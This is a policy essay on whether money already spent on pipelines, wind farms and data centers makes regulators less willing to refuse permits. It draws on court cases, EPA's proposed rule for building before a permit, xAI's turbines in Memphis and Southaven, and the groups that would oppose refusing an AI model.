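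Dakota Access, a $3.8 billion oil pipeline from North Dakota to Illinois, started running in 2017. It needs an easement from the Army Corps of Engineers to pass under Lake Oahe, the source of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's drinking water. In 2020 a federal judge found the environmental review inadequate, canceled the easement and ordered the company to shut the pipeline down. Its owner, Energy Transfer, said a shutdown could cost it billions of dollars, and an appeals court reversed the shutdown order, as Mindock (2026) recounts in *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sues to shut down Dakota Access pipeline*. The appeals court agreed that the easement was invalid, however, so oil crossed federal land without one for more than five years. The Corps could have ordered a shutdown itself but chose not to.

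In May 2026 the Corps granted a new 25-year easement. The approvals raised the pipeline's permitted flow to 1.1 million barrels a day, nearly double its original capacity. KFGO's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe files lawsuit to shut down Dakota Access Pipeline* (2026) puts the current flow at 500,000 to 525,000 barrels a day. The tribe sued again on October 9, asking the court to overturn the easement and to stop oil from flowing under the river until the company's spill response plans meet federal law.

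The Mountain Valley gas pipeline runs 303 miles from West Virginia to Virginia. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved it in 2017, but an appeals court repeatedly threw out other federal permits, including those for crossing a national forest. By 2023 the owners described the pipeline as 94% complete. Opponents, who also counted land restoration, put it near 56%. That June, Congress approved the remaining permits in a law raising the federal debt limit, and barred courts from reviewing those approvals. The appeals court halted work anyway, and the Supreme Court let it resume within weeks. The pipeline opened in 2024 at a cost of about $7.9 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

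The Mountain Valley Pipeline's owners are now extending it. In April 2026, FERC cleared them to start building the Southgate extension in Virginia (Marcellus Drilling News, *MVP Southgate Gets FERC Permission to Start Building in Virginia*, 2026), and the gas company EQT brought the work forward (Marcellus Drilling News, *EQT Moving Up MVP Southgate Construction to THIS YR, Online NEXT YR*, 2026). FERC approved another expansion, MVP Boost, in November while the project still lacked a state permit, according to *FERC approves MVP Boost despite documented harm and missing state permit* (Radmacher, 2026), an account from a group that opposes the project.

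Spire STL, a 65-mile gas pipeline serving St. Louis, had been running for a year and a half when an appeals court canceled its FERC certificate in June 2021. FERC had accepted a contract between the pipeline and a sister company as proof that the public needed the pipeline. Spire's local utility warned that as many as 400,000 customers could lose gas in winter, because it had given up some of its other supplies. FERC issued temporary certificates that kept the pipeline running without interruption until it was approved again in December 2022.

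| Project | Money spent | Share complete when the dispute peaked | Who settled it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoreham | About $5.5 billion | 100% | New York State, by agreement with the utility | Dismantled |
| Zwentendorf | About 5 billion schillings | 100% | Voters, then parliament | Never started |
| Keystone XL | Write-offs of C$2.2 billion (TC Energy) and C$1.3 billion (Alberta) | About 8% | US president | Canceled |
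| Nord Stream 2 | About €9.5 billion | 100% | German chancellor | Never carried commercial gas |
| Tellico Dam | About $103 million by January 1977 | Dam finished, 84–89% of project cost committed | Congress | Reservoir filled in 1979 |
| Dakota Access | About $3.8 billion | 100%, in use | Appeals court, then Army Corps | Running, new lawsuit pending |
| Mountain Valley | About $7.9 billion in the end | 94% by the owners' count | Congress | Running since 2024 |
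| Spire STL | About $290 million | 100%, in use | FERC | Running |

### How judges count the money

Courts affected several of these outcomes by deciding what would happen during the dispute. A company that wants a judge to lift a stop order before trial must usually show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm if the order stays in place, and that fairness and the public interest favor it. Harm is irreparable if money awarded later could not repair it. A purely financial loss does not normally qualify, but judges make exceptions when the loss threatens the whole business or when the company could not recover it afterwards, as with most claims against the federal government.

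The Trump administration tested this rule in August 2025, when it ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm that already had federal approval and was 80% complete. The developer, Ørsted, had spent or committed about $5 billion and expected more than $1 billion in further costs if it had to cancel, according to The Republic's *Federal judge lifts Trump administration’s halt of offshore wind farm project*. On September 22 Judge Royce Lamberth let work resume. According to PBS, he cited losses of $2.3 million a day and a specialized ship that would not be available again until at least 2028.

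The harm Judge Lamberth counted was the added loss from delay, not the $5 billion Ørsted had already spent, which his ruling could not change. That spending still mattered indirectly, because a company that has built nothing has no ship waiting and no crew losing work. Lamberth also considered how far the project had relied on its federal approval.

In December 2025 the administration paused five offshore wind projects, citing national security. One of them, Sunrise Wind, was 45% complete and had cost $7 billion. Judge Lamberth lifted the pause on Sunrise Wind in February 2026, writing that every court to consider the question had found irreparable harm (JURIST, *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress*, 2026).

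The developers also had strong cases on the merits, which matter as much as the harm. In the Revolution Wind case, Lamberth called the order the "height of arbitrary and capricious action" because officials had given no factual findings to support it, WBUR (2025) reported. Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* reported that some judges doubted the government was making its security argument in good faith. A regulator who documented the danger of an AI model would face the same argument about harm but would have a much stronger case on the merits.

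Interior is also asking courts to let it reopen approvals. In August 2026 a federal court let it reconsider permits for Atlantic Shores, which has no turbines in the water, citing "the lack of prejudice to Atlantic Shores", according to Zhang (2026), in *Trump admin to reconsider permits for Atlantic Shores wind project*. In October it asked Lamberth to send back the approval of Revolution Wind, which by then had all 65 turbines and had cost $6.2 billion, according to Gallucci (2026), in *Trump goes after an offshore wind farm that’s already up and running*. The process could last into early 2027. If Lamberth refuses, the two cases will allow a nearly direct comparison of how much construction helps a project in court, though the legal disputes differ. Revolution Wind has meanwhile reached full capacity, according to Canary Media's *A third major US offshore wind farm is now fully operational*.

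The Justice Department's attempt to revoke offshore wind permits has already had political consequences. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill to speed up permits, said "this is how you blow up a permitting deal" (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ moves to revoke offshore wind permits, potentially threatening Senate permitting bill*).

A stop order can also win concessions, even when a court might have overturned it. In April 2025 the Interior Department halted Empire Wind, a wind farm off New York that was about 30% complete. The delay cost its owner, Equinor, some $50 million a week. The department lifted the order a month later, after talks with Governor Kathy Hochul. Administration officials linked the decision to her openness to new gas pipelines, though she denied making a deal. Equinor had so much at stake that a delay of a few weeks was a powerful threat, but the apparent concession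 came from the state.

Judges face a related choice when they find that an agency issued a permit unlawfully. They normally cancel the permit (vacatur), but they may instead leave it in force while the agency corrects the error (remand without vacatur). Under the usual test, from *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), a court weighs how serious the agency's error was against the disruption that canceling the permit would cause.

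This test lets courts openly consider spending. In *California Communities Against Toxics v. EPA* (2012), an appeals court left a flawed air-quality approval in place partly because canceling it would have stopped construction of a power plant, which the judges described as a billion-dollar venture with 350 workers. The judges in the Spire case canceled the certificate even though the pipeline was running, because leaving it in force would encourage FERC to let companies build first and review the need later. The Dakota Access judges reasoned in much the same way about the easement, but they would not let the lower court shut down the pipeline without a separate finding that an injunction was justified. Both pipelines kept operating after their companies lost the permits.

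The Supreme Court made courts less likely to cancel approvals in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). It said that a court need not cancel an approval over a flawed environmental review unless there is reason to think the agency might reject the project after a better one. There will seldom be such a reason when the agency has just approved the project and would now be judging a finished one.

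### What separates the two groups

The amount spent does not explain the outcomes. Shoreham, Zwentendorf and Nord Stream 2 were all complete but failed, and two of them cost more than every successful project except Mountain Valley. Tellico succeeded, though it cost far less than any of those three, even after adjusting for inflation.

Whether a project was in use appears to matter more than whether it was finished. None of the four refused projects had served customers, apart from Shoreham's low-power tests, whereas the pipelines that kept running despite an invalid permit, Dakota Access and Spire, were already delivering oil or gas. Stopping them would have hurt refiners or households as well as shareholders. Electricity users on Long Island had managed without Shoreham and could buy power elsewhere. If the pattern holds for AI, a government would find it much easier to refuse a model after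 training but before release than a few months after customers had built it into their work.

Political support also matters, and it can override everything else. The refusals that lasted came from a governor, a national electorate, a president and a chancellor, and none came from the agency that normally issued the license. The NRC had approved Shoreham. Congress let Tellico and Mountain Valley proceed after courts had stopped them. A statute that tells a regulator to ignore sunk costs, as the Atomic Energy Act did, may therefore fail even if the regulator obeys it, because the legislature can exempt a single project.

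In Michigan, the developer of a tunnel for the Line 5 oil pipeline has approval from one authority but has built nothing. The US Army Corps of Engineers used emergency procedures to approve the tunnel, which would run under the Straits of Mackinac, in August 2026. A week earlier, the state's highest court had ordered Michigan's energy regulators to redo their environmental review, so the project remained stalled, according to Soraghan (2026), in *Trump admin approves Michigan tunnel for oil pipeline*. Because the tunnel has not been built, nobody can argue that refusing it would stop oil or gas already flowing through it.

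These eight cases are a poor sample because people remember them for fights over large, visible assets. Ordinary projects that received a license with a few conditions leave no such record, and neither do projects that companies dropped early because they expected a refusal. The formal model suggests there could be many of these dropped projects. Delay also ends some projects that no official refuses. Dominion and Duke had spent about $3.4 billion on the Atlantic Coast gas pipeline when they canceled it in July 2020, three weeks after winning a Supreme Court case about it. They canceled because lawsuits over other permits had helped push the expected cost from about $5 billion to $8 billion.

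The best systematic data are on nuclear reactors canceled by their owners. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics office, counted 100 reactors that American utilities canceled between 1972 and 1982, mostly because electricity demand had grown more slowly than expected and money had become harder to raise. Construction had barely begun on many of them. This fits the idea that money already spent protects a project. It also fits the simpler explanation that owners cancel weak projects early, so the ones that get far were better to begin with.

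Nobody seems to have done the equivalent count for refusals by regulators. It would have to include every project that applied in a given period and record the share of its cost already spent at each decision, along with any conditions and delays. It would also need some way to allow for the danger each project posed.

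## What happens when data centers are built before their permits?

The owners of the Shoreham reactor finished it before they knew whether they could run it. Since 1977, by contrast, the U.S. Clean Air Act has barred companies from constructing a major new source of pollution until they have a permit. The rule applies to data centers because many burn fuel on site, in gas turbines for power or diesel generators for backup. In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to let developers build much more before they get a permit. The change would undo a policy that EPA officials had defended with a version of the lock-in claim.

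### Why the permit comes first

The permit program, New Source Review, covers plants that could emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry, and smaller plants in some places where the air is already dirty. State and local agencies issue most of the permits. In areas with clean air, an applicant must show that the plant won't push pollution above legal limits and must install the best available control technology. Officials choose that technology case by case and may reject an option that costs too much per ton of pollution removed.

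Congress did not define when construction begins, so EPA officials had to. In October 1978 Edward Reich, an enforcement director at the agency, considered a planned sewage works in which only the sludge incinerator needed a permit. He decided that if nobody would build the works without the incinerator, all construction had to wait for the permit. He reasoned that officials would find it "extremely difficult to deny issuance of a permit" if that left part of the project idle, and he did not want "a 'white elephant' on our hands later on". Justice Douglas had used the same phrase about reactors 17 years earlier.

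That December Reich set a national limit on what owners could do before getting a permit. They could make plans, order equipment, and clear and level the ground, but they could not lay foundations or bury pipes. EPA wrote the limit into its regulations in 1980 and applied it strictly. In 1993 officials ruled that a plant in West Virginia could not dig a 40-foot pit or build a retaining wall without a permit. In 1995 they refused to let builders in cold states pour footings early. John Seitz, who ran EPA's air quality planning office, argued that an owner could otherwise spend heavily and then object that a refusal, or an order to add pollution controls, would unreasonably interfere with its investment.

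EPA gave the worry its lasting name in a 1996 notice that described companies placing "equity in the ground". It feared that once a plant was standing, officials would have less discretion over its permit and citizens would be less able to challenge it. EPA quotes all these documents in *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), the proposal that would abandon them, but neither the quotations nor the agency's own account gives an example of a permit decision that early construction had influenced. Like Douglas before them, Reich and Seitz were predicting how officials would behave.

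### What developers could build early

In September 2025, EPA began to loosen its rule on construction before an air permit is issued. The chip maker TSMC wanted to build the core and shell of a factory in Arizona before it had a permit, and the county's air agency asked EPA whether the rules allowed it. EPA replied that the county could let TSMC build, provided the company left out the polluting equipment and its foundations and pipes. TSMC would build at its own risk, because the county could still refuse the permit. EPA had drafted a similar interpretation in 2020 but never adopted it.

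The May 13, 2026 proposal would write this approach into the national rules for major sources. A developer would need a permit before starting physical work on equipment that emits pollution, or on parts that only such equipment could use.

| Work on the site | Older reading of the rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing and leveling land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Foundations, walls and roofs that could serve many uses | Prohibited if the project depends on the polluting equipment | Allowed |
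| Pipes and wires that bring utilities to a building | Prohibited if the project depends on the polluting equipment | Allowed |
| Foundations with bolts or ducts made for a turbine | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Turbines and generators | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The change would be very large for a data center with its own power plant. *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026), which the Natural Resources Defense Council filed with ten other organizations, gives the example of a site with 200 megawatts of turbines or generators. EPA might treat that site's server halls, racks and cooling as non-polluting, although nobody would build the turbines without them. At the one-gigawatt site described earlier, that treatment would let a developer spend most of the $44 billion before any official had ruled on the turbines.

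Virginia has already done something similar for smaller sources, such as the diesel generators that nearly all its data centers keep for emergencies. Inside Climate News' *Trump’s EPA Seeks Looser Construction Rules for Gas Plants, Data Centers* reports that guidance from January 2026 lets developers build the computer halls first, as long as the generators are not in the same building. Developers may also run ductwork several feet out of the building, but may not lay the generators' foundations.

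EPA bases the change on a new reading of the Clean Air Act, under which companies need a permit only to construct something that emits pollution. It finds no sign that Congress cared about "the balance of power between regulators and permit applicants". It also says that the old rule delays projects without improving air quality, and that businesses should decide for themselves how much money to risk. In its announcement, EPA (2026) said the change would help make the United States "the AI capital of the world".

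The environmental groups answer that the Act requires a permit for a whole "facility". In areas with dirty air, officials must also compare alternative sites, sizes and production processes before they issue a permit, and that comparison makes little sense if the building is already standing. The groups' argument seems the better of the two, though no court has decided what counts as the start of construction.

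EPA planned to finish the rule by September 2026, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond in *EPA Clarifies Its Interpretation of What Constitutes Begin Actual Construction*. *EPA Data Center Permits Raise Local Concerns* (Waters, 2026) reported that the rule was still a proposal in the middle of that month. On October 15, *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* (Jones, 2026) described the year's changes as a mix of guidance, proposals and policy commitments. Opponents would normally have to wait for a final rule before challenging it in court.

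A second proposal, from July, would let states decide whether to give public notice and take comments before approving certain smaller sources. EPA received more than 4,200 comments on it and had not finalized it by October 6 (Jones, 2026, *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback*). If both proposals took effect, construction of a data center could be well advanced before its neighbors learned that it needed an air permit.

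### Can officials ignore the money?

EPA accepts that developers who had already invested in construction might once have swayed inexperienced permitting officials. It no longer worries about this because state and local agencies have run the permitting program for nearly 50 years. The environmental groups point out that officials gained this experience while the rule against building before getting a permit prevented most such early investment, so their experience shows little about how they would behave without the rule.

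Some officials expect that early construction would sway them. When EPA floated the idea of allowing it in 2020, the National Association of Clean Air Agencies, which represents 156 state and local agencies, called the money owners would already have spent on construction "a serious concern" and said that owners would apply legal and political pressure. Minnesota's pollution agency wrote that early building would give developers "too much leverage over the permitting authority", especially where a project had public money or promised jobs. Agencies have an interest in keeping their powers, but they rarely volunteer that they might give way, so these letters deserve some weight, although they are only forecasts. Other agencies disagreed, and Alaska's air permits manager asked EPA to let owners do more before getting a permit.

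The groups also argue that the proposal must be either useless or harmful. If building early does not affect permit decisions, they say, a company unsure of approval will wait, and a company sure of approval loses only a little time by waiting. They conclude that the option to build early helps companies much only if it influences officials.

That argument gives too little weight to the value of opening sooner. Suppose the early work costs $500 million, is worthless without the permit, and would let the data center open three months sooner, with each month worth $100 million. The developer gains $300 million if officials approve the permit and loses $500 million if they refuse. Building early is profitable on average whenever the chance of refusal is below 37.5%, even if the work has no influence on officials. Three months is a modest assumption, since Indiana, one of the states the groups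 cite, allows 270 days for a major permit.

The argument about pollution controls is much stronger, and it holds even if officials are unbiased. Suppose a device would remove 100 tons of pollution a year. If the developer designed the building around it, it would cost $500,000 a year, or $5,000 a ton. If the building were already finished and had no room for the device, moving walls and ducts might raise the cost to $1.5 million a year, or $15,000 a ton. An official who normally requires controls costing up to $10,000 a ton would require the device in the first case but not the second. The equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from turbine exhaust, for example, needs space for itself, an ammonia tank and maintenance crews.

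Early work complicates the hold-up claim because it can make the condition the regulator wants more expensive, as with the monitoring system in the bargaining example.

EPA says officials must leave the cost of altering finished work out of the calculation, and that owners may have to rebuild. It asked for comments on whether the rule should explicitly ban officials from considering an applicant's losses. The environmental groups would want that ban if the rule went ahead, but they doubt it would be enough, because applicants supply the cost estimates and officials may not be able to tell which costs come from rebuilding. The groups also cite Arkes and Blumer on the sunk cost effect.

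### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, went further than the proposed rule would allow, by running the turbines themselves without permits. It opened its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, before the local grid could supply enough power, and brought in gas turbines on trailers. The county health department treated them as temporary equipment that needed no permit for up to a year. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. That July the county gave xAI a permit for 15, with limits on their emissions. By then the company had more power from the grid and was taking some turbines away.

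xAI did much the same across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data center, Colossus 2. State regulators also regarded turbines on trailers as mobile equipment that could run for a time without a permit. In March 2026 the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines. Four months later, Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reported on regulators' emails showing that xAI had installed 59 turbines without permits.

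The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued on April 14, 2026, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary installed and ran 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without permits or the best available controls (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports alleged emissions of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, at least 20 times the level at which a new plant needs a major permit.

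The Justice Department sided with xAI and asked Judge Debra Brown to dismiss the case on constitutional grounds, but she refused on October 19. The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On October 30, Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan, which removes one of the company's main defenses. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*). The company has asked a federal appeals court to pause the case.

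The turbines themselves can hardly have made it difficult for regulators to refuse permits, because trailer-mounted turbines have a high salvage value and their owner can drive them to another customer. The large loss would come from idling the data center they power, at about $0.7 billion a month for a one-gigawatt site. Under the Clean Air Act, courts can impose civil penalties of up to about $124,000 a day for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of the 27 turbines, the maximum would be about $100 million a month. A company in that position could save far more by running the turbines than it would pay in fines, so only an order to switch them off would be a serious threat.

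Both sets of regulators eventually gave xAI permits, as the lock-in claim predicts. But both had accepted from the start that temporary turbines needed no permit, and local leaders had wanted the data centers before xAI spent anything there. This case therefore doesn't show how much of the outcome was due to the spending and how much to that early support.

### From turbines to models

None of these officials ruled on what Colossus 2 would train. If Judge Brown shut the turbines down, xAI would lose computing power but keep the weights of Grok, its AI model, and could run them elsewhere. If the turbines stay on for years, air regulators might lose leverage over the power plant, but a future licensing official would have the same legal power to refuse the next Grok as if xAI had waited for every permit.

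Building a data center before it has permits can also affect the regulation of AI models. xAI got its computing power months sooner than it would have by waiting, so its models may exist before Congress has decided whether to license them. A finished model can in turn affect decisions about the data center. According to Bot Mutiny, xAI's request to the appeals court defended the data center's power supply by saying that the military relies on Grok for targeting.

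Early construction could weaken some conditions on models for the same reason it weakens pollution controls. A future license might require a developer to keep its model weights in secured rooms, or to install equipment that lets inspectors check what the chips are computing. Either would be cheaper to design into a data center than to add to a finished one. The timing of construction would not change the cost of conditions on the model's behavior or its users.

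Reich's test for the sewage works also suggests where a preconstruction license for AI would apply. He asked whether anyone would build the rest of the project without the part that needed a permit. Developers would build most data centers even if they could not train a particular frontier model there. Under his test, construction could therefore go ahead, but the training run would have to wait because it has no purpose without the model.

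## Who fights a refusal once the assets exist?

EPA officials worried about their own resolve, but in the reactor and pipeline disputes a legislature, a governor or a head of government often made the final decision. Politicians respond to organized groups, and more of these support a finished project than a planned one. Its shareholders, lenders and employees, the utility that built lines to serve it and the town that counts on its taxes all know what they would lose if it were refused. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such groups tend to out-organize the public. People who stand to lose a great deal have reason to fund a campaign, while millions who would each gain a little leave the work to others.

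Data centers also create organized opposition among their neighbors. Spending on AI therefore adds people to both sides, though both groups may care more about the buildings than about the models.

### Does owning something change politics?

A few studies have measured how owning assets affects political behavior. Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (*Valuing Peace*, 2019) gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to trade for up to seven weeks. Those voters moved toward parties more supportive of the peace process, apparently because trading made them more aware of what conflict costs the economy. Hall and Yoder (*Does Homeownership Influence Political Behavior?*, 2022) matched property deeds to voting records in Ohio and North Carolina. People voted more in local elections after buying a home, and the effect was almost twice as large when zoning was on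 the ballot.

The closest evidence on refusing dangerous assets comes from coal. In *Prospects for Powering Past Coal*, Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues (2019) compared countries that had promised to phase out coal power with those that had not. The countries that had promised mined and burned less coal and had older power plants. Old plants have less value left to lose, so this fits the lock-in claim. But countries that depend less on coal would find it easier to give up anyway, and a comparison between countries can't fully separate the two explanations.

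### What governments have paid to close power plants

Germany shows how much it can cost to overcome this resistance. In 2010 the government extended the lives of its nuclear reactors, but a few months later, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, it set dates for closing them all. The constitutional court upheld the closures in 2016 but required compensation for some lost generating rights and for investments owners had made in reliance on the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion, and the Swedish company Vattenfall dropped an international arbitration claim. The last reactors closed in 2023.

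The coal phase-out cost far more. A 2020 law set 2038 as the final date and promised €4.35 billion to two companies that burn lignite, a soft brown coal. The law came with a promise of up to €40 billion for the mining regions. Owners of hard-coal plants could bid in auctions for payments to close them. Vattenfall won a payment to close its Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had opened only in 2015 at a cost of about €3 billion.

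*Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* (Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2024) finds that more than half of the countries with phase-out pledges have policies to compensate those who lose. The payments total over $200 billion (range $163–258 billion), and about half comes through international schemes. Most of the money goes to companies and to national or regional governments, and only a small share goes directly to workers. Countries with more ambitious pledges pay more, perhaps because compensation makes ambitious pledges possible or because faster closures do more damage. RenewEconomy quotes the researchers as calling compensation "essential" for a large and rapid phase-out. China and India, which have over half of the world's coal plants, have no phase-out plan.

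In the United States, utilities built expensive power plants, many of them nuclear, while regulators guaranteed them customers. In the 1990s several states let customers buy from cheaper suppliers. The rating agency Moody's estimated in 1995 that utilities could be left with $135 billion of stranded costs, meaning investments that competitive prices would not repay. Federal regulators let utilities recover such costs in wholesale markets, and many states added a charge to customers' bills. Pennsylvania, for example, let the Philadelphia utility PECO collect $5.26 billion.

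California's legislature passed its version unanimously in 1996, which suggests how well compensation can quiet opposition. The law froze customers' rates, and utilities used the gap between those rates and the falling cost of wholesale power to pay off their old plants. When wholesale prices soared in 2000, the utilities could not raise their rates, and one of the largest, PG&E, went bankrupt the following year. Elsewhere, some nuclear plants whose owners had collected stranded costs became very profitable once natural gas prices rose. A government that compensated AI companies for empty data centers could likewise pay for assets that later regain their value, as the unexpected recovery in chip rents suggests.

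### Who would lose from a refusal in late 2026?

The broadest argument for protecting the AI industry is that the whole economy depends on it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, tested this with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. He estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 the data center buildout had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because three-quarters of the extra investment went on imports. Including the accompanying rise in stock prices brings the total to about 0.6%. These estimates suggest a much smaller role for data centers than Data & Society's earlier claim that they accounted for almost all growth in the first half of 2025.

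In Furman's model, losing both the buildout and the stock gains would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which is not a recession. He cautions that this is one model. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2026) saw a greater danger, attributing about a third of growth in late 2025 to AI investment and the extra spending of people whose technology shares had risen.

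Share prices give many more people a stake. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that households spend 2.7 cents more for each added dollar of stock wealth. On that estimate, a $3 trillion fall in the stock market would reduce yearly consumption by about $81 billion, or a quarter of one percent of GDP. Econbrowser also warns that a disorderly fall would make people more cautious, with effects that are hard to predict.

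Refusing one model would not by itself cause losses on this scale. But investors might read it as a sign of stricter policy to come, and Econbrowser lists a change in how people perceive the policy environment among the things that could lower expectations for AI. An official might therefore fear the market's reaction more than the loss of the model. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so investors' reaction to a refusal of its newest model would show in its share price within minutes.

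Lenders are harder to identify. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) projects that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That is 3.63% of GDP a year, a larger share than past booms in railroads, highways or telecommunications took. Companies increasingly pay for the buildout through debt structures that hide the real risk, according to Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026). Investors who don't know they hold this debt can't lobby to protect it. In a crisis, though, a government that doesn't know where the losses will fall might rescue the whole industry to be safe.

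Electric utilities and their customers gain a stake in a data center when the utility builds to supply it. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will need five gigawatts, and Meta is paying for ten new gas-fired plants to supply it, according to Climate and Community. The utility, Entergy, projects that its agreements with Meta will benefit its customers by about $2.65 billion over 20 years (Depp 2026, *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*). Customers who expect a data center to lower their bills have a reason to want it to stay open.

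Few people work permanently in a finished data center, so the workers with the most at stake are those who build the next one. Furman finds that spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13% over the past year after adjusting for costs, so the building trades have few other large projects to move to. Some local governments depend heavily on revenue from existing data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster, gets more than a third of its general revenue from them. Other governments have given up much of this revenue. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research projecting that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost the state $3.3 billion.

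The federal government has become an investor as well as a regulator. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants a national pause in data center construction, lists direct federal investments in AI companies, tax breaks, and a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will power Microsoft's data centers. Foreign governments have money in the industry too. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a $100 billion AI fund created by the United Arab Emirates.

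Officials who see AI as a contest with China defend the industry because they want the most capable models to be American, and they would want this even if the developer had spent almost nothing. Their support does not always help the developer, because they may want to keep a model from foreign customers if they think it is powerful enough to matter in that contest.

These groups would lose very different amounts depending on what the government refused.

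| Group | Refusal of one unreleased model | Refusal of all models above a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's shareholders | Cost of the model and its expected sales | Much larger losses, at several companies at once |
| Landlords and lenders | Little, if the developer can still pay | Lower rents and weaker collateral |
| Utilities and their other customers | Almost nothing, if the site runs other models | Cost of unused plants and lines that contracts do not cover |
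| Construction workers | Little | Fewer new sites |
| Host towns | Almost nothing | Lower tax revenue if buildings empty |
| Business customers | A product they have not used yet | Several future products |

The developer would have few allies with money at stake if the government refused a single unreleased model. A threshold rule would bring nearly everyone in the table into the fight.

### What the industry has said and spent

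There is little evidence that AI companies defend models by pointing to past spending. No one seems to have argued in a public lobbying document that officials should approve a model because its developer has already paid for it. This may be because no American agency licenses models, so companies have had no license refusal to fight. They may also make the argument in private.

The public arguments are mostly about future investment. Depp, writing on the free-market blog Truth on the Market, warns that if a state forbids a data center, the project will move and take its investment and tax revenue with it. The closest examples of companies defending existing assets are Prologis's lawsuit over its partly built site in Ohio and xAI's claim that the military relies on Grok. Both concern buildings or their power supply.

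The industry has tried to influence who writes the rules. The NYU Stern center reports that Meta and OpenAI have each spent tens of millions of dollars to counter AI regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, received major donations from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Much of the money went into one New York congressional primary, which Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, lost in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), a summary of an analysis by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, together spent $21.3 million for and against him.

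The general election went worse for the industry. Crypto and AI companies spent $250 million on the midterms (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). The side they backed lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had a result by the next morning. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides of those 12 races and $28.3 million on the winning sides. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans they supported lost. Democrats won control of Congress that night, so many of these candidates might have lost with any backer. Still, the results suggest that money alone can't protect the industry from an unfavorable Congress.

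### The opponents that data centers create

Opposition to construction grew quickly in early 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, nearly as much as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the number fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. These figures, like the 2025 totals, include projects that were only delayed.

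Legislators in 14 states then proposed statewide moratoria in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. New York imposed a one-year moratorium on permits for the largest sites. In August, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, froze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state finished an audit. Depp reports that the queue for connections in Texas had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that many of the applications were speculative.

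In the November midterms, voters approved nearly all of the local data center restrictions on the ballot and elected governors in Texas, Georgia and Maine who had called for pauses in construction. Democrats also won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996, according to Ruddock. In Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 local measures, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers" (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ruddock notes that voters also cared about living costs and the conduct of the Trump administration, so these victories can't all be attributed to data centers.

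Public opposition had grown within months. Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reported that half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* reported similar opposition three weeks after the vote.

Stopping new construction may help the owners of existing data centers, because scarcer space commands higher rents. Higher rents make these owners richer and give them more to defend. They also raise the salvage value of a site whose developer can't release its newest model, because another tenant will pay more for the space. A moratorium on buildings could therefore make it easier for a government to refuse one model.

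Utilities have responded to the backlash by changing who pays if a data center closes. The consulting firm E3 counted at least 38 special rates for very large customers, called large-load tariffs, between 2018 and early 2026, 30 of them from the last two years. Depp, who cites the count, notes that an industry group paid for the report. These tariffs may require a data center to sign a long contract, pay for power it reserves but does not use, pay part of the construction costs in advance and pay a fee if it leaves early. AEP Ohio designed its tariff to protect other customers from paying for abandoned equipment.

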